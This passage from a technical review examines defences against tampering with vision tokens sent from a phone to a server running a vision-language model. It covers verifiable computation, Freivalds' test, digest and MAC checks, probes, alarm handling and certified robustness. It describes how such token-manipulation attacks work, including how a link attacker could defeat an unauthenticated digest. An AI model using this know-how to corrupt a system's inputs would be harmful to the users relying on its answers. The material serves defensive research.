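1. The provider divides the model's operations into two or more consecutive parts and commits to what went into and came out of each.
2. The challenger recomputes the parts and picks the first whose output exceeds the tolerance.
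3. They repeat this with the chosen part until one operation remains.
4. A referee checks that operation against a mathematical limit on rounding error. If this is inconclusive, a small committee reruns the operation and votes using the measured tolerances.

With two parts per round, a dispute took 11 to 13 rounds for the four models tested. During the dispute, the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times the computation of a normal run. When nobody objects, the only slowdown comes from settings that make the software more predictable, which added 0.3% to the running time of an 8-billion-parameter language model.

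TAO's comparison is better suited to detecting changes to a few tokens than one based on averages, because it includes the 100th percentile, which is the largest error. One altered token accounts for only 0.08% of the numbers in the matrix, so it hardly affects the 99th percentile, but negating it would probably produce the largest error by far. A single error above the limit is enough to start a dispute.

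Yao and colleagues also attacked their own system by adding small errors throughout three models to change a prediction. None of the attacks succeeded within the measured tolerances, and 1,000 honest inputs per model caused no false alarms. When the system used only the mathematical limits, which are 100 to 1,000 times looser for language models, up to 2.4% of attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded. These results are for FP32, so they are weaker evidence about phones that use two-byte or quantised numbers, where the tolerances would have to be much wider.

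TAO also needs a challenger who can rerun the model on the same input. If the input is a private photograph, the challenger has to be the server or someone else the user trusts with it.

### Proofs of correct computation

In principle, cryptography can remove the need to share the photograph. A zk-SNARK is a short proof that a computation was done correctly, which anyone can check without seeing the computation's private inputs. The phone could prove that the agreed encoder produced its tokens from a photograph with a given hash. The server would check the proof without receiving the photograph or running the encoder. If even one token didn't follow from the photograph, producing a valid proof would be infeasible, whatever the manipulation budget.

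The problem is that creating the proof takes a lot of time and memory. *DiFR* reports that the zkLLM system needs 986 seconds of preparation and 803 seconds of proving for one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters, and that another system takes 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion. Ong and colleagues report that zkLLM uses 23.1 GB of GPU memory. They describe the 803 seconds as the time needed to check the proof rather than create it, but under either reading, zkLLM cannot deliver a verified answer within seconds.

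Yao and colleagues cite proving times of tens of seconds for small image classifiers and tens of minutes for large language models, and checking times of seconds. The vision encoder in the receipt example is between the two in size, but a phone has much less memory and computing power than the machines that produced these figures. Most such proof systems also work with integers, so the phone would have to run an integer version of the encoder and send that version's tokens.

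Alaa and colleagues come closest to this setting, since they attach zk-SNARKs to the messages between the two halves of a split model during training. Although they describe the proofs as guaranteeing honest computation on both sides, the proofs cover only the calculation W′ = W + K·U, which updates the model's parameters W using a contribution U with weight K. They don't cover the layers that turn an image into features, so a client could invent its features and still prove that it did this calculation correctly. The design also relies on a trusted outside machine to create the proofs, although Alaa and colleagues note that a sufficiently powerful client could do this itself.

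## Checks made by the edge device

The edge device holds the photograph, the question and the true tokens, so it can check the server's work without sending the photograph anywhere or guessing what normal tokens look like. But it has less computing power than the server, so a check is only worthwhile if it takes much less computation than running the whole model.

These checks assume that the device is honest, since malware that alters tokens before sending them can also skip a check or ignore its result. They can help against an attacker on the link or in a relay, and some can also help against a dishonest server or worker. Zhang and colleagues tested none of these checks.

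### Returning a digest of the tokens

The server can hash the tokens it received and send back the result, called a digest. The device hashes its own copy and compares the two digests. Both machines hash stored bits instead of recomputing anything, so the comparison needs no tolerance for numerical differences, and a single changed bit makes it fail.

This works only if the device can authenticate the reply. On an unprotected link, an attacker could defeat the check like this:

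1. The attacker reads V and forwards the altered matrix V̂.
2. The server replies with an answer and the digest of V̂.
3. The attacker computes the digest of V, which requires no key, and substitutes it for the server's.

The device then finds a match. An attacker who controls the return path could also leave the tokens alone and simply rewrite the answer.

A digital signature from the server prevents both. The signature should cover the digest, the question, the answer and a random number that the device chose for this request, which prevents replay. If the server signed the digest and the answer separately, a relay could submit the request twice, once with V and once with V̂, then combine the digest of V with the answer computed from V̂.

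When the device and server share a key, a MAC on the upload is usually better than a digest signed by the server, because the server can reject altered tokens before it runs the model. A signed digest suits a device that has only the server's public key and connects through a relay that decrypts traffic. A typical hash and signature add 96 bytes, and a phone can hash the tokens in a few milliseconds.

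However, the digest shows only which tokens arrived. A dishonest server could return the right digest and run the model on something else.

### Freivalds' test

To guard against a dishonest server, the device has to check the computation itself. Most of a neural network's work is matrix multiplication, and in 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds described a way to check a matrix product that is much faster than computing it. Tramèr and Boneh (2018) applied this test to neural networks in *Slalom*.

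Suppose the server claims that Y is the product of the tokens V and a weight matrix W. The device does the following:

1. It waits until it has received Y.
2. It picks a secret vector s, drawing each entry at random from a set S of allowed values.
3. It computes Ws, then V(Ws), and separately computes Ys.
4. It rejects Y unless V(Ws) = Ys.

In a small example, the rows of V are two tokens, (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weight matrix W has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If an attacker negates the second token on its way to the server, the second row of Y becomes (−43, −50). If the device picks s = (2, 3), then Ws is (28, 38), V(Ws) is (104, 236) and Ys is (104, −236). The second entries differ, so the test fails and also shows which token changed.

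A correct product always passes the test, but a wrong one can also pass by chance. Let d be the difference between a wrong row of Y and the correct one. At least one entry of d, say dⱼ, is not zero. Whatever the other entries of s are, at most one value of sⱼ makes d · s equal zero. The test therefore misses the error with a probability of at most 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of allowed values, and k independent repetitions reduce this bound to 1/|S|ᵏ. The bound is the same whether one number is wrong or all of them are, so keeping the manipulation small doesn't help the attacker.

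Tramèr and Boneh run the test twice per layer with about a million allowed values. For a network of 50 layers, the chance of accepting a wrong result is less than 1 in 22 billion.

The device must draw the secret vector s after the claimed product Y is fixed, because an attacker who knew s could construct a wrong Y that passes. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a version that fixes both matrices and the claimed product before it draws the vector. The device also needs the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that a cryptographic commitment to secret weights is not enough by itself, so a company that keeps its model private could not offer the test in this form.

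### What the test costs a weak device

One run of the test takes only 9.2 million multiplications, compared with 5.1 billion to multiply the receipt's tokens by a 2,048 × 2,048 weight matrix.

The problem is the data transfer. At two bytes per number, this Y is as large as V, so returning it over 5G takes another 1.7 seconds at the speed used earlier. A language model computes several such products in each of dozens of layers, so checking them all would require returning hundreds of megabytes or more.

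*Slalom* puts the verifier in the same machine as the graphics processor. A protected area of the main processor sends the multiplications to the graphics processor, checks the results and does the remaining steps. This processed 6 to 20 times as many images per second as running everything in the protected area. But it moved more than 50 MB per image for VGG16, which would take about 18 seconds over 5G. Tramèr and Boneh say this much communication would be prohibitive between machines in different places.

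A verifier inside the server also starts from the tokens that the server received. If someone altered them on the link, every product will be correct for the altered tokens, so the test will pass. To detect the change, either the device must run the test with its own V, or the tokens must reach the protected area with a valid MAC.

If the device checks every product against its own tokens and does the remaining steps itself, the return path needs no separate authentication. A wrong product would pass the check only by a very lucky guess, whoever supplied it.

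Transformers raise two further difficulties. One is attention, which compares tokens with each other. With 1,225 image tokens, it can produce 1.5 million scores for each attention head in each layer. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) leaves these scores on the graphics processor and has a protected processor verify the calculations. For prompts of 6,000 tokens, this produced the first token of the answer 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as a design like *Slalom*'s. The verifier also sits beside the graphics processor, so it likewise cannot detect tokens altered on the link.

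The other difficulty arises when the model generates its answer, because each step multiplies a weight matrix M by a single vector x, and Freivalds' test then takes about as much work as the multiplication itself. In *Maverick*, Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) avoid this with an error-correcting code G. Their method computes Q = GᵀM in advance. To check a claimed result y, the client compares a random combination of t entries of Qx with the same combination of the corresponding entries of Gᵀy.

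Without the code, a check of only a few entries would usually miss a single wrong number in y. The code spreads any error over at least a share δ of the entries, so the chance of missing it is at most

(1 − δ)ᵗ + 1/(|F| − 1),

where |F| is the number of values that an entry can take. Repeating the check lowers this chance further.

With this method, a laptop and a desktop computer generated text from Qwen3-32B 81 to 270 times as fast as they could alone, while verifying the server's results. Merbaum and colleagues used a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, about 45 times the 5G speed in the receipt example. They also describe the client's storage needs for the precomputed data as a key bottleneck. A phone would probably struggle to meet both the bandwidth and storage requirements.

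Exact tests like these work on integers, so *Slalom* and *Maverick* both round the model's numbers first. In *Slalom*, this lowered the accuracy of the image classifiers by less than half a percentage point. Nobody appears to have published a trial of Freivalds' test on altered vision tokens, although the error bound would apply to them too.

### Recomputing a sample later

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *VeriSplit*, designed a check for a smart camera that borrows a gaming PC in the same home to run its model. It delays the verification until the camera has time to spare:

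1. The PC runs the model, builds a hash tree over the inputs and outputs of every layer, and returns the root with the answer.
2. Later, the camera asks for a random sample of the intermediate values.
3. The PC reruns the model on the stored input to regenerate them, and proves that they belong to the original tree.
4. The camera recomputes the sampled values and compares.

The root stops the PC from running a cheaper model and switching to the right one only when the camera asks for proof.

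In the receipt example, the server's tree would include a hash of the tokens it received. The phone could compare that hash with a hash of its own tokens. This is effectively the digest check, and it catches any altered token. As with the digest, the phone must be able to authenticate the tree's root.

Sampling the tokens instead would be much weaker. If the device checks a of n values and b of them are wrong, it misses them all with probability

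C(n − b, a) / C(n, a),

where C(n, a) is the number of ways to choose a items from n. A check of 13 of the 1,225 tokens, about 1%, would miss 122 altered tokens 25% of the time and a single altered token 99% of the time. *VeriLLM* makes a similar objection, that the probabilistic checks in *VeriSplit* can't guarantee the detection of sophisticated tampering with a model.

The verification is also slow on weak hardware. A Raspberry Pi 4 took 1,746 milliseconds to run VGG16 by itself and 491 with help from the PC, but verifying 1% of the intermediate values took another 1,503. Checking every answer would therefore take longer than running the model locally. The device saves time only if it checks fewer than about 83% of its answers, unless it runs the checks when it would otherwise be idle. *VeriSplit* is also less suited to long-distance connections, and it is designed to detect a cheating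 worker, not someone who alters tokens in transit.

### Comparing answers with a smaller model

The device could instead run a small model on the same photograph and question, and flag the request if the two answers differ. This covers tampering on the link and at the relays, workers and server, because the check doesn't depend on where the answer went wrong.

The server's and device's models sometimes give different answers even without tampering, and how often they do determines the false alarm rate. Suppose the server's model answers a share p of questions correctly and the device's model a smaller share q. The server's model must be right and the device's wrong on at least p − q of the questions, so their answers differ at least that often. If each question has one correct answer, the two answers can differ only when at least one is wrong, which happens on at most (1 − p) + (1 − q) of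 the questions.

Zhang and colleagues report clean accuracies on MMBench of 88.39% for Qwen-72B and 76.54% for Qwen-3B. If these were the two models, between 12% and 35% of clean requests would raise a false alarm. The rate would be about 30% if their errors were independent, but models from the same family probably get many of the same questions wrong, which would lower it. Even at 12%, the earlier example of 10 altered requests in 10,000 would produce nearly 1,200 false alarms.

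A real device would probably do worse, because its local model would probably be weaker than Qwen-3B. The server runs Qwen-3B in the receipt example, and a phone that could run it comfortably would have little need for the server. A local model that scored 50% on MMBench would disagree with Qwen-72B on at least 38% of clean requests.

Running a second model also uses up the computation that the split was meant to save. On the board that Hsu and colleagues tested, even a very small model took longer to run in full than to split with a server. An early exit, a small output layer attached partway through a network, needs much less computation because it uses features the device has already computed. It suits an image classifier with a fixed list of labels, but a vision encoder with an early exit can't answer an arbitrary question about a receipt.

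A narrower comparison may work better. The phone could use ordinary text-recognition software to list the amounts printed on the receipt, then flag any total that isn't among them. This would catch an invented total but miss an answer that gives the subtotal instead.

### Checking the form of the answer

The device can also check whether the answer has the right form. For example, a question about a total should produce an amount of money, and a yes-or-no question should produce yes or no. This check takes almost no computation and applies to an attacker at any position outside the device.

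A form check might catch many sign flips in the Qwen models, whose near-zero scores on HallusionBench probably reflect unreadable output. Zhang and colleagues report accuracies but no sample outputs, so this explanation is an inference. Qwen-72B scored 0.11% with a tenth of its tokens negated. If readable answers were right about half the time, as guesses would be, only about 0.2% of its answers were readable, and a form check would flag nearly all the rest.

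The same reasoning gives a weaker result for InternVL-4B, which scored 36%. At most 72% of its answers would have been readable, so the check would flag at least 28%. The two larger InternVL models scored 69% and 73%, so there is little evidence that their output was unusable.

The MathVista results are harder to interpret. The Qwen models scored between 16% and 19% even with every token negated, so either they still produced some usable answers or the scoring program gave credit for unusable ones. Repeating the experiment and saving the models' outputs would show which.

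A subtle alteration would easily pass this check. For example, tokens copied from an edited photograph could make the model answer £84.20 instead of £34.20, and both are well-formed amounts. The check mostly catches failures that a person would notice anyway, so it is more useful when another program reads the answer.

### Sending probes with known answers

The device can mix test photographs with its real requests and check whether the server's answers to them are correct. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) describes probes of this kind for detecting changes to a model's weights. Each probe is an ordinary input, adjusted slightly so that even a small change in the weights visibly changes the output. The probes still look like normal inputs, so an attacker should find them hard to recognise. In the paper's tests, fewer than 10 probes detected altered models more than 99% of the time.

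That works because a changed weight stays changed between requests. Altering a request does not change the model, and He and colleagues explicitly exclude the integrity of individual runs from their threat model.

The chance that probes catch an attacker who alters only some requests follows the same formula as for random audits. If an attacker alters a random tenth of all requests, and every altered probe gives a visibly wrong answer, ten probes have a 65% chance of revealing the attack. Probes can't detect an attacker who alters only one particular receipt, but a random audit might select that receipt.

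Some probes would still return the right answer after their tokens were altered. Masking a tenth of the tokens barely lowered Qwen-72B's score on MMBench, so a general question about a picture would rarely reveal the masking. A request to transcribe a page of dense text might be more sensitive, because the answer depends on many more tokens. He et al. altered weights, not tokens, so their detection rate doesn't apply here.

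Each probe takes as long to send as a real request. Ten probes the size of the receipt would add about 50 million bytes and 17 seconds of transmission over 5G. The device also shouldn't reuse probes. The same photograph normally produces the same tokens, so an attacker who sees an identical matrix twice can guess that it is a probe and choose not to tamper with it.

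## What to do when a request is flagged

Even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose attackers alter one request in 10,000. On a clean channel, the basic autoencoder detector from *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* caught 94.5% of altered feature maps and wrongly flagged 0.4% of unaltered ones. At those rates, it would raise about 95 true alarms and 4,000 false ones in a million requests, so only 2.3% of its alarms would be correct. On a noisy channel, where its false alarm rate was 30%, only 0.03% would be correct.

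If π is the share of requests that attackers alter, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, the odds that a flagged request contains altered tokens are

π/(1 − π) × D/F.

An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of tampering by D/F, which is about 236 on the clean channel and 3.2 on the noisy one. The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on the starting odds. If an attacker controls a café's Wi-Fi and alters 1% of the requests passing through it, 70% of the clean-channel detector's alarms there are correct. The server should take a run of alarms from one network more seriously than the same number spread over all its users.

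A failed message authentication code (MAC) check is much stronger evidence. It means that the message changed, although the cause could be a fault rather than an attacker.

### Resending, checking again and refusing

Asking the device to resend its tokens takes another 1.7 seconds over 5G or 6.1 seconds over 4G. Resending helps if the cause was temporary, such as radio noise or an attacker who alters only some messages. It doesn't help if the photograph is merely unusual, because the same tokens will get the same score. A compromised device can also resend the same false tokens.

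The server can also compare the two copies. If the link delivers exact bits and the device resends stored tokens, the copies should be identical, and any token that differs is suspect. An attacker can evade this check by making the same change to both copies, so the second should travel by another route, such as the mobile network instead of Wi-Fi. With a MAC, the server can instead wait for a copy that verifies.

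A slower second check works best if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the second check had the same clean-channel rates as the first and its errors were independent, 85% of the requests that failed both checks would contain altered tokens, but the combined detection rate would fall to 89%. Two checks that both look for unusual tokens would tend to flag the same odd photographs, so the gain would be smaller.

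Recomputing the tokens from the photograph is a better second check, because its errors come from rounding rather than from unusual images. If the server does this for 0.4% of requests, it repeats 0.4% of the encoder's work and receives an average of about 12,000 extra bytes per request. With a 30% false alarm rate, it would repeat nearly a third of the encoder's work. Once the server has an authentic photograph, it can also answer the question from its own tokens instead of repairing the ones it received. However, the user has to accept the loss of privacy.

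Refusing every flagged request would turn away 42 unaltered requests for each altered one at the clean-channel rates, and about 3,100 at the noisy-channel rates. Refusal is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 42 or 3,100 times as much harm as a refusal, depending on the channel. A wrong answer might do more than 42 times as much harm when a robot is about to move heavy equipment, but probably not when a shopper is adding up receipts. The true break-even ratio is higher still, because the model would have answered some of the altered requests correctly.

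### Alarms that an attacker provokes

An attacker on the link can already deny service by dropping messages, so triggering alarms gains them little unless the response does more harm than a lost message. Flipping a single bit makes the MAC check fail, and an automatic resend then makes the phone transmit another five million bytes. If the server bans devices after repeated alarms, a few altered messages could lock out an honest user. If the device responds to an alarm by switching to an unprotected connection, the attacker can remove the protection by triggering an alarm.

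A compromised device can also waste the server's computing time by making every request look suspicious. If clean requests trigger a recomputation 0.4% of the time, this attack triggers 250 times as many. The operator can limit resends and recomputations for each device. After a device reaches the limit, the server should refuse its flagged requests. If the server accepted them unchecked, an attacker could use up the limit first and tamper afterwards.

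Refusals also reveal information about a statistical or learned detector. An attacker who can see which altered requests get through can keep adjusting the tokens until a request passes. A slower check run in the background reveals less, provided the server's replies and response times don't show when it ran. MACs don't have this weakness, because a failed guess at a tag gives the attacker no useful information for the next guess.

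### Zeroing suspicious tokens

If a detector identifies the suspicious tokens, the server may be able to answer without them. The simplest repair is to set them to zero, which is also what the masking attack does. The masking results from Zhang and colleagues therefore show how accurate each model would be if the detector found every altered token and flagged no others. The table gives accuracy on OCRBench, in per cent, with a manipulation budget of 10%.

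| Model | Clean | Negated tokens left in | Tokens zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 78.9 | 35.7 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.7 | 19.8 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 84.0 | 2.0 | 82.9 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.3 | 18.0 | 79.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82.7 | 68.6 | 81.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 86.6 | 82.3 | 85.7 |

Zeroing the negated tokens works better than leaving them in place for all six models, but it isn't always a good repair. On MMBench, it lowers InternVL-38B's score by only 0.5 points but reduces Qwen-7B's from 79.87% to 24.69%.

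A real detector would also flag some clean tokens. InternVL-38B could tolerate many such mistakes on MMBench, where it scores 85.91% with 30% of its tokens zeroed and 84.75% with half of them zeroed. An operator could therefore set a low threshold for this model and discard several clean tokens for every altered one. This would not work for Qwen-7B, whose score falls to 7.35% when 20% of its tokens are zeroed. The experiments don't show how much damage a few negated tokens would do if the detector missed them.

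Zeroing also can't restore what the attacker destroyed. If the altered tokens cover the total on the receipt, the total will still be missing after the repair. The model should then reply that it can't read the amount, but it might guess instead. The server could reduce this risk by telling the user which part of the image it discarded.

### Removing or replacing them

The server could remove suspicious tokens from the sequence instead of zeroing them. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, but it may work better for Qwen-7B, whose unexpectedly large loss on MMBench suggests that the zeros themselves do harm.

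One possible reason is that a zeroed position can still influence the rest of the computation, because the first layer of the language model adds information from other positions to it and the next layer rescales the result to a standard size. A removed token has no position, so it can't do this. If the server removed tokens, it would need to keep the original position numbers of the remaining ones so that removals don't shift the tokens after them. Rerunning the MMBench test with tokens removed instead of zeroed would show whether this explanation is right.

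Another option is to replace each suspicious token with the average of its unflagged neighbours. Suppose all tokens have the same length, and the true token and its eight neighbours all have a cosine similarity of 0.5 to each other. The average is then 0.75 token lengths from the true token, which is only slightly better than zeroing, where the distance is one length. If the similarity is 0.9, as it might be on blank paper, the distance falls to 0.34, so averaging works best in uniform regions, where there is little information to restore.

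It also works poorly when the attacker alters a solid block, because most of the altered tokens then have no clean neighbours to average. Any altered token that the detector misses contaminates the replacements around it.

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) provides some evidence on how to represent missing data. Levine and Feizi trained image classifiers on pictures with most of the pixels missing and compared two ways to mark the gaps. A special code for "missing" gave 96.72% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 78.25% on CIFAR-10. Filling the gaps with the average pixel value gave 96.27% and 77.71%.

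Levine and Feizi's explanation for the small difference is that the average, a shade of grey, is not necessarily a common pixel value, so the gaps remain recognisable. Averaging neighbouring tokens would hide the gaps, which could lead the model to treat invented content as real. Training the language model to recognise a special "missing" token might be safer but would require changing the model.

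### Answering on the device

The device can also discard the server's answer and run a smaller model itself. If it used Qwen-3B in place of Qwen-72B, accuracy would fall by about 12 points on MMBench and 5 on OCRBench. Zeroing a tenth of Qwen-72B's tokens lowers accuracy by about 0.1 points on MMBench and 1.1 on OCRBench, so repair is more accurate if the detector can find the altered tokens. Running a smaller model doesn't require finding them, and it works even if the attacker altered every token.

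The average MMBench score would fall by about 0.05 points if the device did this for 0.4% of requests, and by 3.6 points at a 30% false alarm rate. A phone that can't run Qwen-3B comfortably would need a smaller model and lose more accuracy on each flagged request. None of this helps if the attacker controls the phone.

### Majority votes over random subsets

Levine and Feizi's main contribution is a defence that doesn't need to identify the altered inputs. They designed it for pixels, but the same reasoning applies to tokens:

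1. The server picks k of the L tokens at random and leaves out the rest.
2. It runs the model on those k tokens and records the answer.
3. It repeats this many times and returns the most common answer.

A subset that contains no altered tokens gives the same answer as it would have given before the attack. Altering a tokens can therefore change the share of votes for any answer by at most the probability that a subset contains at least one of them,

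Δ = 1 − C(L − a, k) / C(L, k),

where C(n, k) again counts the ways to choose k items from n. If an answer receives more than 1/2 + Δ of the votes, it must also have had a majority among the original tokens. The server can then issue a certificate, which is a guarantee that no alteration of up to a tokens changed the result.

The limit Δ applies in both directions, so the server can calculate the certificate from the tokens it received without seeing the originals. But it has to assume a maximum value for *a*. It also has to estimate the vote share from a sample, so the guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%.

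No answer can receive more than 100% of the votes, so Δ must be below 1/2, which means the probability that a subset has no altered tokens, roughly (1 − ρ)ᵏ, must exceed 1/2. The winning answer must also lead by a large enough margin. The table shows both requirements for the 1,225 tokens in the receipt example.

| Altered tokens | Largest possible k | Votes needed at that k | A smaller k | Votes needed at that k |
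|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122 | 6 | 96.8% | 3 | 77.0% |
| 12 | 68 | 99.8% | 30 | 75.8% |
| 1 | 612 | 99.96% | 300 | 74.5% |

With a 10% budget, the model would have to answer from six tokens or fewer, which is too few to read a receipt. Smaller budgets don't help much. If the total covers four tokens and the model needs all of them, a random subset of 68 tokens will contain all four about nine times in a million. Even a subset of 612 will do so only 6% of the time, so the correct total could not win a majority. The encoder mixes some information between tokens, which might help a little, but this kind of certificate is better suited to questions that many parts of the image can answer.

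Levine and Feizi's results for pixels show a similar trade-off. On MNIST, keeping 45 of the 784 pixels gave 96.72% accuracy and a median guarantee against changes to eight pixels. On ImageNet, keeping 1,000 of 50,176 pixels gave a median guarantee of 16 pixels, or 0.03% of the image, and accuracy was 61%, compared with 76.15% for an unprotected classifier. The guarantees are conservative, since an actual attack on the MNIST classifier had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed.

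They used 10,000 subsets to estimate each vote share. At 68 tokens per subset, that would mean processing 680,000 image tokens, 555 times as many as in the original request. A smaller sample may be enough when the answers agree. If 100 subsets of 30 tokens all give the same answer, the true vote share is at least 97% with 95% confidence, well above the 75.8% needed for 12 altered tokens. Those subsets contain 3,000 image tokens, about 2.4 times the original number, although the model also has to process the question 100 times.

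### Certified defences against altered patches

Newer certified defences for vision transformers protect image classifiers from changes confined to one square patch of pixels, such as a sticker. Many hide different parts of the image in turn, using masks arranged so that at least one covers the patch wherever it is.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that earlier certificates of this type fail if someone has already altered the image, which is the case the server has to handle. The certificate requires every masked version to get the same label as the unmasked image. But if a patch changed the label, the mask that covers the patch restores the original label. The two labels then disagree, so the defence may return the right label but can't certify it.

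*MRCert* solves this by trying combinations of up to four masks. It can certify an altered image if it finds one mask that keeps the label the same whatever three more masks hide. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 500 ImageNet photographs with an adversarial patch 16 pixels wide, about 0.5% of the image. The undefended transformer classified 14.6% correctly and *MRCert* 62.4%. *MRCert* correctly classified and certified 35.1% of the photographs that the undefended model got wrong. An earlier masking defence, PatchCURE, was more accurate overall, at 67.6%, but certified none of these.

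With a patch 32 pixels wide, *MRCert*'s overall accuracy fell to 49.0% and its certified share to 24.8%. Certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. That speed might be acceptable for a few flagged requests. Defences that vote over partial views of an image can also certify altered inputs, but the best of the three that Zhou and colleagues list scored 71.4% on clean ImageNet images, compared with 81.3% for *MRCert*.

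*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% certified accuracy for a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet photograph, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser, an earlier defence that combines pairs of masks. *CertMask* applies only one mask at a time and arranges the masks so that exactly six cover any possible patch. If the predictions disagree, it returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the most common label if no label does.

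This rule seems to leave a gap in the guarantee. A mask that covers only part of the patch might also restore the correct label, which would then appear seven times or more. The defence would then fall back on the most common label, which could be the attacker's. The defence's certified accuracy should be treated with caution until someone has checked the proof against this case.

None of these patch defences guarantees protection against 122 altered tokens scattered over an image. An 11 × 11 block of tokens is closer to the kind of patch they are designed for, but it covers almost 10% of the image, nearly five times the area of the larger patch in the *MRCert* tests. The defences also return labels from a fixed list, whereas a vision-language model generates free text.

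### Certificates for generated text

Written answers are harder to count as votes because the model can word the same answer in several ways. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adds random noise to many copies of the image, collects the model's answers, uses a second language model to group those that mean the same thing, and returns one from the largest group.

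If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the answers falls in the winning group, no change to the pixels with a total length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the winner, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. This guarantee covers generated text, but only against limited changes to the image itself, not against changes to tokens after encoding.

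The experiments by Seferis and colleagues were also narrower than their theory, since they tested whether replies from LLaVA 1.6 were harmful or harmless, not whether full answers agreed. On four data-centre graphics cards, generating and checking replies took 2.8 seconds for 100 noisy copies and about 38 seconds for 1,000. The certified distance with 100 copies was about half that with 10,000.

Seferis and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds as long as the second model is wrong less than half the time. However, the proof assumes that there are only two kinds of answer and that mistakes are equally likely in either direction. If the second model sometimes matched £84.20 with £34.20 but never judged two answers of £34.20 to be different, it would overcount the answers of £34.20, and the guarantee could fail.

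Certificates for language models have a similar limit. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a defence that counters added text by randomly deleting tokens from the prompt. Its certified accuracy depends closely on how well a detector performs on the original text, so the certificate appears to cover the detector's verdict, not the wording of an answer. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that it is still difficult to certify the whole process of combining images with text and generating an answer. It also places attacks on internal representations largely outside current guarantees.

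Random subsets could in principle provide a guarantee that covers both altered tokens and generated text. Levine and Feizi's limit doesn't depend on the kind of answer the model gives, so for short answers the server could count identical strings instead of using a second model to group them. This might work for asking whether a photograph shows a receipt, since many small subsets could contain enough evidence, but it would rarely work for asking what the receipt's total is.
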